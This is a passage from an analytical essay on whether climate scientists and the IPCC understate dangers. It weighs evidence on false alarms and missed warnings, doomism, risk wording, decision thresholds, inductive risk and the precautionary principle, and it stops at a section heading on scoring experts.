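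One can get roughly this count from the 2013 paper by ignoring the projections that were about right. Brysse and colleagues list six things that had changed faster than expected: sea level, ice-sheet melting, ocean heat, Arctic sea ice, rainfall in wet regions and carbon dioxide emissions. The 1990 temperature projection, by contrast, was too high.

The evidence is weaker than 6.25% suggests. Excluding emissions, five of the remaining six were too low, and at least five would be too low by chance 11% of the time (7 in 64). Ocean heat, ice-sheet melting and sea level are also linked, so it is fairer to count them as one. That leaves three out of four too low, and at least three would be too low by chance 31% of the time (5 in 16).

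The selection of cases could matter even more. If projections missed equally often in both directions, but researchers were three times as likely to publish a comparison when the change was faster than expected, three-quarters of the published comparisons would show underestimates. A set of seven such comparisons would include at least six underestimates 44% of the time, even though the projections were unbiased. Lists of failed alarms have the same flaw. People still talk about Wadhams's forecast because it failed so badly, and because opponents of climate policy find it useful.

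A complete list would start from a fixed set of documents, such as every Summary for Policymakers that the IPCC has approved. It would include every projection, right or wrong, that gives a quantity and a date that has passed. Whoever compiled it would choose the scoring rules before looking at the results, correct for actual emissions, and group linked variables. They would also record the size of each miss relative to the stated range, because the calculation above counts a one-centimeter error the same as a one-meter error.

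The list would also need to include dangers that assessors considered but chose not to quantify. One would compare what the assessment said about each danger with what individual scientists were warning about at the time. The rapid ice flow that the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea level table would count against the IPCC, and the methane pulse it judged very unlikely in 2013 would count in its favor.

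## Does restraint protect the credibility of science?

Scientists may have a good reason to hold back an alarming estimate. A warning is useful only if people believe it, and people may stop believing scientists who have warned of dangers that did not occur. On this view, some understatement now is justified if it makes people more likely to listen later, when the evidence is strong.

Trust seems easier to lose than to regain. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which 103 college students judged how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. They expected bad news to lower their trust more than good news would raise it. Climate scientists probably face a similar disadvantage, because a projection that comes true gets little attention, while people can quote a failed one for decades.

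Opponents do quote failed predictions, as newspapers did with NASA's 1992 warning about Arctic ozone. The Issues & Insights editorial *Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live* (2026) discusses one man's prediction that humans would be extinct by 2026. It calls him a crank but groups him with "the global warming crowd", in which it includes Al Gore and the UN Secretary-General.

Scientists can look like alarmists even when their warnings are accurate. If they correctly put the chance of each of five unrelated disasters at 20%, there is still about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them will happen.

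A warning that goes beyond the evidence can also damage scientists' credibility. An essay in Asterisk cites a 2018 Guardian headline that gave the world 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe". The IPCC had found that 2030 was roughly the deadline for keeping warming to 1.5°C, a target diplomats had chosen. Someone who sees no sudden catastrophe in 2030 may conclude that the scientists were wrong. But the essay notes that campaigning around the target arguably worked, since it helped bring about large American investments in clean energy.

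Most of these arguments are reasons to avoid exaggeration, but they don't justify stating less danger than the evidence supports. The example of the five disasters comes closest to justifying that, but it works only if people forget the stated odds or never understood them.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who later taught at Stanford, gave the best-known description of this dilemma in *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But they also wanted to reduce the danger of climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist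 had to find the right balance between "being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics usually left out the last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions an early attack in the *Detroit News*. The economist Julian Simon went further in the American Physical Society's newsletter in March 1996, quoting Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider (1996) replied in the same newsletter that he had never said this. By then Simon had told the editor that the quotation was wrong, but he still defended a shortened version of what Schneider had actually said.

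Schneider explained that he had been objecting to sound bites, which are too short to cover both the dangers and the caveats. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by articles and books that give the details. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that science addresses what can happen and how likely it is, while deciding what to do about it depends on values.

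His explanation is convincing on the main point, since someone recommending dishonesty is unlikely to have added that he hoped to be both effective and honest. But "we have to" can sound like advice. When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the full passage to clear him, the first commenter saw no real difference between the two versions.

A researcher who publishes papers and turns down interviews can mostly avoid the bind. But scientists who write an IPCC summary have to decide which caveats to leave out, so they face it even if they don't want to influence anyone.

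The episode gives some support to both sides. Critics used one loosely worded remark for decades, which is a reason for scientists to choose their words carefully. But Schneider never said the most damaging sentence that Simon attributed to him, so more careful wording would not have prevented it.

### Doomism and its critics

Doomism is the belief that climate catastrophe is already unavoidable and that action is therefore pointless. People often use the word more loosely for any very bleak account of the future.

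In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in *New York* magazine. He described famine, economic collapse and unbearable heat in a world that did little to cut emissions, and he blamed part of the public's complacency on what Hansen had called "scientific reticence". Sierra Club's *Fear Factor* defended the article as a thought experiment and reported that it had become the most-read in the magazine's history.

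Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017) collects reviews by climate scientists, who gave the article a credibility score of −0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2. Michael Mann objected that Wallace-Wells exaggerated the near-term threat from frozen methane and misread a correction to one satellite record as evidence of much faster warming. Daniel Swain thought the article described the worst consequences accurately but didn't make clear to readers how likely they were. Alexis Berg doubted that the article reflected what scientists believed, although Wallace-Wells had based it on dozens of interviews.

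Other reviewers were more sympathetic. David Archer of the University of Chicago found errors but did not object to the tone. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn supported discussing unlikely scenarios because they account for much of the total risk. The magazine later published an annotated version with several corrections. The article exaggerated some of the science, but it described what might happen if people failed to act, so it was not doomism in the strict sense.

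A paper by Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria who works on sustainability in business, comes closer. *Deep adaptation* (Bendell, 2018) concluded that climate change had made the collapse of society inevitable in the near term. A journal had rejected the paper, so his institute released it, and people downloaded it more than half a million times in a year. By his account, one reviewer asked him not to dishearten readers, which is the sort of pressure the least-drama claim describes. But the reviewers also asked him to build on existing scholarship. Bendell replied that there was none in management studies, and later acknowledged that he had not known about research on catastrophic risk in other fields.

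In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) attacked the Deep Adaptation paper. All three belonged to the protest group Extinction Rebellion or similar climate movements. They agreed that some form of collapse was plausible if governments did too little, but denied that it was inevitable.

The critics mainly disputed Bendell's use of two feedbacks, melting sea ice and escaping methane. He had cited Peter Wadhams's view that an ice-free Arctic summer would add half as much warming as carbon dioxide had already caused, which the critics calculated to be about 0.4°C. They cited a research review that put the figure at about 0.15°C. They also pointed out that Arctic permafrost and hydrates released 2 to 10 million tons of methane a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels.

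Bendell defended his choice of sources by arguing that the IPCC had a record of underestimating the pace of change, and he cited Brysse and colleagues on scientists' tendency toward moderation. Nicholas and colleagues accepted that this tendency existed but didn't think it justified disregarding the IPCC in favor of scientists like Wadhams, whose predictions had been worse. They were right, but the case also shows how understatement can damage an assessment's credibility, because readers who learn that the official figures have been too low may turn to less reliable sources.

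Bendell replied in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here* that the critics had misrepresented his paper 26 times. He said, for example, that he had not opposed cutting emissions and had called such work "more critical than ever". His 2020 revision kept his belief that collapse was inevitable but added that the paper did not prove it, which conceded much of his critics' argument.

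Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, is a doomist by any definition. In an interview with Kanth in *On Imminent Human Extinction* (2018), he said it was too late to avoid or delay extinction and predicted that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026, but in December 2026 more than 8 billion people are alive. Before that interview, he had expected extinction in about a century, then by 2050, 2035 and 2030. Nicholas and colleagues note that he had also predicted the end of civilization by 2018.

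McPherson told Kanth that the journals he relied on were "incredibly conservative", and that if they were wrong, things were probably worse. This takes the least-drama claim to an extreme, because it leaves no way for reassuring evidence to change his mind. More restraint by climate scientists would not have stopped him, since he was not one of them and they rejected his predictions.

### Does doomism delay action?

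Mann argues that doomism is as dangerous as denial, because someone who thinks warming is unstoppable sees as little reason to cut emissions as someone who thinks it is a hoax. According to Lefroy's summary in *A doomscrollers guide to climate hyperbole*, Mann's book *The New Climate War* treats doomsayers as one of the groups standing in the way of climate action.

Nicholas and colleagues cite a survey of 50,000 people, in which those who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behavior or support climate policies. This fits Mann's argument, but a survey can't show whether fatalism makes people passive or people who don't want to change find fatalism convenient.

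Bendell points to an initial study that found the opposite, with people who expect collapse being more likely to take a lead in their communities. The study has the same weakness, because people who are already active may read more about collapse. Bendell's paper was popular in Extinction Rebellion, whose members were willing to be arrested to demand emissions cuts, so the belief does not paralyze everyone. Nicholas and colleagues acknowledge that some readers find it a relief.

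Others object that accusing people of doomism discourages legitimate work on worst cases. Bendell calls it an undefined, pejorative label that leads people to dismiss ideas without considering them. MR Online complains that the loudest critics of Wallace-Wells dismissed him as a "catastrophist". The label does cover very different claims. Wallace-Wells described what could happen without emissions cuts, while McPherson said that nothing could prevent extinction, so an argument against McPherson's claim does not refute Wallace-Wells's.

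In 2022 Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and colleagues made a stronger version of this case in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that scientists had neglected catastrophic outcomes, including human extinction, partly because they tended to err on the side of least drama. They also thought that knowing the worst cases could encourage action, as research on nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament in the 1980s. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate researchers already relied too much on implausibly high emissions scenarios.

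Both sides may be right. A researcher can assume extreme warming and study only its effect on wheat yields, so a literature full of studies that use RCP8.5 may still contain little about famine or war. But it is hard to find evidence that accusations of doomism have silenced anyone. Kemp's paper appeared in a leading journal, and Wallace-Wells turned his article into a best-selling book.

### Experiments with alarming messages

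Experiments avoid the survey's problem because researchers assign the reading at random. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 Berkeley undergraduates a news article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, those who read the dire ending became more skeptical of global warming. This result supports restraint, but the sample was small, and the two endings differed in how hopeful they were as well as in how alarming they were.

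Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a far larger test in *Science Advances* in 2024. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or to one of 11 short exercises or messages suggested by experts. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Others made the problem feel closer to home or asked people to write a letter to someone in a future generation.

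The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. The best exercise for strengthening belief in climate change raised it by 2.3%, and the best for policy support raised it by 2.6%. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 exercises increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

The result for sharing helps explain why alarming stories spread so widely. It is weaker evidence about doomism, because a message can be frightening without claiming that nothing can be done. Trust in scientists was not one of the four outcomes, so the study does not show whether gloomy messages damage it.

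### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"?

The wording of a cautious statement can have drawbacks of its own. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) tested the IPCC's term "unlikely" (at most 33%) against phrases such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people in total.

In one experiment, 481 British residents imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist called a 3°C rise either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In a separate task about sea level, 60% chose a rise outside the range of the models as an example of an "unlikely" rise, while 11% chose one as an example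 of "a small possibility".

Another experiment showed newspaper headlines to 414 people. The positive wording made readers think more scientists would agree, but the size of the effect depended on the subject. It was very large for rising temperature in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) and small for falling rainfall in Africa (0.21).

In a further experiment, 802 people read one of four statements attributed to the IPCC.

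| Statement about warming of 3°C | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The wording made no significant difference to how concerned people were in this experiment. In another experiment, with 873 people, the phrase "a small probability" did raise concern.

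One possible explanation is that many participants already expected severe warming. Someone who thinks 3°C is probable may assume that other scientists would object to a colleague who calls it unlikely. The results fit this explanation, because the effect on perceived agreement was small or absent when the projection was higher than people expected. If so, "unlikely" makes scientists look divided only when readers think the outcome will happen.

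The University of Essex announced the findings under the headline *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025), but the experiments measured perceived agreement, evidence and concern rather than trust. Officials who read IPCC reports for work may also react differently from the British public. Still, "a small probability" is as accurate as "unlikely" and no more alarmist, so the IPCC could probably adopt it with little downside.

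### Do advocacy and uncertainty cost scientists trust?

Scientists who speak out often worry that taking a political position will damage their credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain research finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility fell noticeably only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he urged strong action on climate change in general. With about 200 people per statement, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

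The evidence on admitting uncertainty is mixed. Juanchich and colleagues cite some studies in which it made speakers seem less competent and others in which it increased trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust in it only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in vague words lowered trust more.

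Trust also depends on how scientists present a worst case. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a national sample of Americans a prediction of future sea level rise. Adding both a best case and a worst case increased trust in scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when participants also read that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects.

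This last result is awkward for assessors. The IPCC faced a similar problem in 2007, when it had a range for sea level rise but could not put an upper bound on faster ice flow. Being open about such uncertainty may not win readers' trust, so an assessor who wants to seem reliable has an incentive to play it down.

### What happens after a false alarm?

The fear of crying wolf is about warnings that fail. *Apocalypse now?*, a paper that counted 48 failed predictions of climate catastrophe, argued that such failures undermine trust, but it did not measure trust. The most direct evidence of how failed warnings affect trust comes from weather warnings, which people can check within hours.

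In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and computer advice. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. This suggests that stating the probability of a danger can protect credibility better than issuing fewer warnings.

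False alarms seem to matter outside the laboratory too. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed between 12% and 29% more people where false alarms had been more common by one standard deviation. But in 2015 Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes, not only if they thought it often raised false alarms.

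Opinion polls give a rough idea of how long a loss of public confidence in climate science lasts. According to surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. Between those surveys, hackers released climate scientists' emails, and opponents accused the scientists of manipulating data. By September 2012 the share was back to 70%. The polls measured belief in warming rather than trust in scientists, and the recession may have contributed to the fall, but they do not suggest that the damage was permanent.

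Repeated false alarms probably make people less responsive, so the fear of crying wolf has some basis. The experiments give much less support to the idea that scientists lose trust whenever they describe a frightening possibility, admit uncertainty or call for action. But most of these experiments measured reactions within minutes. In the first experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, half the participants finished within five minutes. Such studies would not detect any loss of trust that builds up over years of failed predictions. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to question the same people before a prominent prediction fails and again several years later.

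## How much evidence should a warning require?

False alarms and missed warnings both do harm. How sure scientists should be before they warn people depends on how the two harms compare.

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed warning. Anyone who warns risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Anyone who stays silent risks a missed warning, at an expected cost of p × M. Warning is the better choice when silence has the higher expected cost, which happens when

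p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a missed warning would harm society 19 times as much as a false alarm. Then F is 1, M is 19, and society should want a warning whenever the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The scientist who must give it may face different consequences. Newspapers may ridicule her for a false alarm, while few people will blame her for saying nothing. If a false alarm harms her four times as much as a missed warning, her threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

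When the probability is between 5% and 80%, a warning would benefit society, but she has reason to withhold it. At 30%, society's expected loss is 5.7 if she stays silent and 0.7 if she warns, while her own is 0.3 if she stays silent and 2.8 if she warns. She need not lie or misread the evidence, and she and the government could agree that the probability is 30%. If the evidence strengthened by five percentage points a year, she would speak up 15 years after a warning would first have benefited society. A scientist who isn't thinking about her career can also stay silent too long if she applies her field's usual standard of proof to every question.

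These numbers are invented, and the evidence that scientists suffer for false alarms is mixed, so four to one may be too high. Society's threshold is also higher than 5% if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. If that adds 3 to the harm from each false alarm, F is 4 and the threshold is 4/23, or about 17%. That effect is a reason for restraint, but it does not justify a threshold of 80%.

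A low threshold for warning produces many false alarms. If scientists warned of 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, about 90 of the warnings would be false alarms. But if missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, staying silent about all 100 would be as bad as about 190 false alarms.

A volume from the National Academies describes a similar rule that the economist Talbot Page proposed in 1978 for environmental risks. Page thought that when the possible harm far exceeds the benefit, regulators may need only a reasonable suspicion of harm, and should not wait until harm is more likely than not. The volume adds that real problems are seldom so simple, because regulators often have to judge how dangerous a substance is as well as whether it is dangerous.

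### Can scientists leave the threshold to others?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether choosing a threshold is part of a scientist's job. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that it is. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

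Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". If Rudner was right, a climate scientist who says nothing until the evidence is overwhelming has judged whose losses matter, whether or not she realizes it.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. Both can use the same probability, compared with different thresholds, whereas a single verdict would not suit both. Similarly, a 10% chance of a one-meter rise in sea level may be a good reason to move a planned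 power station but not a beach café.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and he admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also noted that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a probability that they are true.

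Rudner's objection seems weak as logic, because people can be 10% confident of something without first accepting a statement about their confidence. It is stronger as a description of how people produce probabilities. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and earlier work, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors, and others who later reexamined the slides counted different numbers of cancers. Classing doubtful slides as cancer leads to more false alarms, while classing them as harmless misses more real tumors, and this choice affects any probability of harm calculated from the counts.

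The philosopher Katie Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, though she concedes that critics were right to fault his original argument. She argues that people who advise governments cannot in practice avoid value judgments when they report their findings.

Others still defend the ideal of keeping values out of science. In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists can achieve this by hedging. If they are unsure whether the sea will rise by a meter, they can say that it might, or give a range wide enough to be beyond reasonable doubt. They then don't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong, because an error is so unlikely. MacGillivray (2019) also criticizes the argument from inductive risk and defends value-neutral risk assessment, an ideal he thinks most risk assessors share.

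### What reporting probabilities would solve

Jeffrey's proposal would remove much of the least-drama problem. The scientist with the 80% threshold would say nothing about a danger she thinks 30% likely. If she only has to report a probability, her threshold no longer matters. She may still understate the probability, but a government with a 5% threshold will act whether she reports 30% or 15%. Her caution changes the decision only if she reports less than 5%.

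For unlikely disasters, a small adjustment to the estimated probability can change what a government does. Suppose three defensible methods put the chance of an ice-sheet collapse at 3%, 8% and 15%. An assessor who fears raising a false alarm can choose the first method, perhaps because it has the longest record of published use, and the government will do nothing. The assessor can defend every step and has not accepted any hypothesis.

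One case shows how hard it can be to tell such a choice from good judgment. In 2005 an experiment that ran simplified climate models on many computers implied a chance of nearly 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. Brysse and colleagues complain that the IPCC's 2007 report barely explored what such high values would mean. But a share of model runs is a probability only if the runs are a fair sample of how the real climate might behave. The IPCC's very likely range now ends at 5°C, so the IPCC was probably right to give the runs above 8°C little weight.

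Converting a probability into words can also obscure whether it passes a 5% threshold, because the IPCC's "very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%. A scientist whose estimate runs from 7% to 15% has to choose between "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

Betz's hedges are safe, but they can be useless for this decision. The IPCC's 2007 statement that it could not exclude a larger sea level rise was true and required no value judgment about errors. But a planner can't compare "cannot exclude" with a threshold, since the phrase fits a 1% chance as well as a 30% chance. Media reports can also omit hedges. A 2014 study by William Anderegg and colleagues examined media coverage of the 2007 sea level estimate. According to CIRES's *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), only about 30% of media reports mentioned that the estimate left out much of the possible change in the ice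 sheets.

So under Jeffrey's reply, part of the problem recurs when scientists choose the probabilities. Publishing a probability is still better than saying nothing, because other scientists can challenge the number and later compare it with what happened.

### Why the 95% convention guards against false alarms

Many scientists use a fixed threshold rather than choosing one for each problem. To test whether hurricanes have become stronger, for example, a researcher starts by assuming that they have not. She reports an increase only if chance alone would produce one at least as large as she measured less than 5% of the time. This is what people usually mean by "significant at the 95% level". This 5% is different from society's threshold in the earlier example, which was the probability that a danger is real.

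The convention limits false alarms to 5% of the cases in which nothing has changed. It does not limit missed warnings, whose frequency depends on the size of the real change and the quality of the data. Suppose hurricanes have become stronger by twice the standard error of the measurement (the typical size of its random error). The table shows how often a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase, would miss the increase.

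| False alarms allowed when nothing has changed | How often the test misses the real increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 2% |

With the usual 5% significance threshold, the researcher misses the increase more than a third of the time. More data would reduce both false alarms and misses, but the number of hurricanes in the 1980s is fixed.

In a newspaper article, Naomi Oreskes called the 95% level "a convention, a value judgment" with no basis in nature. Rudner made much the same point in 1953, quoting a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the common levels. Brysse and colleagues add that some statisticians regard a missed effect as a missed opportunity rather than an error. Brysse and colleagues think a high standard of evidence is probably good for science when no policy depends on the answer, and they acknowledge that the IPCC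 treats uncertainty with more nuance.

In *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (Error Statistics, 2015), the lawyer Nathan Schachtman objected that Oreskes had confused the 95% level with "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. He was right that they differ. The legal standard concerns how sure a jury should be that a defendant is guilty, while the 95% level means that a test will give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 10 are real, and their tests detect 64% of the real ones. They will find about 6 real effects and get 4 or 5 false alarms from the other 90. Around 40% of their significant results will be wrong, so the 95% level can be less strict than it sounds.

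According to CIRES, Anderegg and colleagues argued that climate scientists may miss more real effects by trying to avoid false alarms. They compared the IPCC's low sea level estimate of 2007 with its error about the Himalayan glaciers. The sea level case fits their argument fairly well, but the glacier error came from a bad source, not from a low standard of proof. Neither case involved a significance test, so they provide little evidence about the 95% convention.

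### Did warming cause this storm?

Scientists who study whether warming contributed to a particular heat wave, flood or storm have disagreed about which error to avoid. They usually compare the probability of such an event in today's climate with its probability in a simulated world without human influence. If a heat wave has a 4% chance each year now and would have had a 1% chance without warming, then warming has made it four times as likely and accounts for three-quarters of today's risk.

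Other scientists proposed a "storyline" method, which takes the weather pattern as given and estimates how much warming worsened the result. The 2013 floods around Boulder, Colorado, show the difference. One climate-model study found that warming had, if anything, made such heavy rain less likely there. Kevin Trenberth and colleagues replied that models simulate such weather patterns poorly, and pointed to unusually warm water off Mexico, which had supplied the storm with extra moisture.

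*Climate Change Attribution* (Lloyd and Oreskes, 2018) reports that most specialists reacted very negatively to the storyline proposal, and some said it weakened standards or abandoned scientific method. In a conference abstract, Lloyd and Oreskes state that storylines may overstate the human contribution, while the usual method may understate it. They think the right choice depends on which error matters more in a given case. *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) applies the idea of inductive risk to the same dispute.

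The two methods also answer different questions, so a scientist can use both without taking a view on which error is worse. A coastal planner probably needs to know how often floods will come, while an engineer repairing a dam may care more about how much extra rain a given storm will bring. Much of the anger may have arisen because people treated an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

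A 2019 study of tropical cyclones gives more direct evidence that the standard of proof can change the conclusion. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) describes how Thomas Knutson and ten co-authors judged the same evidence twice. Under the conventional standard, which aims to avoid false alarms, they had low confidence that humans had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they tried instead to avoid missing real effects, and asked only what was more likely than not, 10 of the 11 concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense since the early 1980s, and eight thought that human influence had contributed.

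A reader who saw only the first answer could easily have thought the experts doubted any link, when most of them considered one probable. But this does not show that the experts were afraid of drama, because they chose to publish both answers and suggested that planners might want to act on the second.

Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to use "more likely than not" routinely, because it is the standard in most civil lawsuits. That standard suits a court deciding who should pay for damage, because wrongly making a company pay (F) is about as bad as wrongly leaving a victim without compensation (M). When F equals M, the threshold is 50%. But a warning about a possible catastrophe may be worth giving at 5%, and "more likely than not" would be far too strict for that. Reporting the probability would let courts and planners each apply their own threshold. Oreskes co-wrote all three of these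 papers on attribution, so they are not independent support for the least-drama claim.

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to lower the standard of proof. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Brysse and colleagues interpret the principle as advice to prepare for the worst while hoping for the best. They point out that governments cannot follow this advice if scientists understate what the worst might be.

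The principle rules out waiting for certainty but does not specify how much evidence is enough. The words "cost-effective" also make the consequences of a false alarm relevant again. Always preparing for the worst would go further. It resembles minimax, the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He considered it too cautious as a general rule but thought it made sense in some situations, though nobody had explained which ones.

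Preparing for the wrong danger can also kill people. In early 1976 an influenza virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. According to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, about 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among people who had been vaccinated, and the government stopped the program.

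Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion and killed 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented a financial loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 3.5% (135 ÷ 3,900). Lawsuits and state spending eventually brought the program's cost to about $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%. If the vaccine had prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be about 12%. Including deaths from influenza and from the vaccine would probably lower the threshold.

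The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared, as one member of its vaccine committee suggested. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long. If they were wrong, stockpiling would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm. Scientists can warn early without recommending the most drastic response, and a less drastic response requires less evidence to justify.

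People can also invoke precaution against both of two alternatives. John Graham, a policy scholar, argued that fear of accidents had halted the building of nuclear power plants in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels, which people then also wanted to restrict as a precaution. Hansen and Tickner reply that the economics of nuclear power had already turned bad. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner are probably right that fear was not the main cause. But Graham's general point still holds, because anyone deciding whether to restrict nuclear power has to count the harm from whatever replaces it.

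### How many alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner also tried to find out how often precaution leads to unnecessary regulation. They collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions and checked each against scientific reviews. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the swine flu vaccinations, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

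| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

They conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The list includes acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, which does show that critics often use the term carelessly. But the list can't show that false alarms are rare, because its cases came mostly from a few books and articles, not from a complete set of precautionary rules. It would miss an unnecessary rule that nobody complained about.

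The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if a regulator acted and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although the scare led many British parents to refuse it. They class mobile phones as unsettled. Of the 32 cases they decided, 4 were false alarms. If all the unsettled risks turned out not to exist, the share would be 36 of 64, or more than half.

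In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and uncertain statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that few alarms were false.

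A low rate of false alarms can mean that regulators are waiting too long to act. Suppose they restrict 100 substances, each with a 30% chance of being harmful, and failing to restrict a harmful substance does 19 times as much damage as restricting a harmless one. About 70 of the restrictions will prove unnecessary, yet all 100 were worth imposing. If only 5 in 100 proved unnecessary, regulators would on average have been 95% sure of harm before they acted, and they would probably have left many dangerous substances on the market while they waited.

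## Can the bias be measured and corrected?

A government that has chosen a threshold for action still needs a probability to compare with it. If assessors tend to understate dangers, the government would like to know by how much, so that it can correct their figures. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for measuring how well individual experts judge uncertainty. Researchers have since used it to produce one of the most cited estimates of how far melting ice sheets could raise sea levels.

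### Scoring the experts

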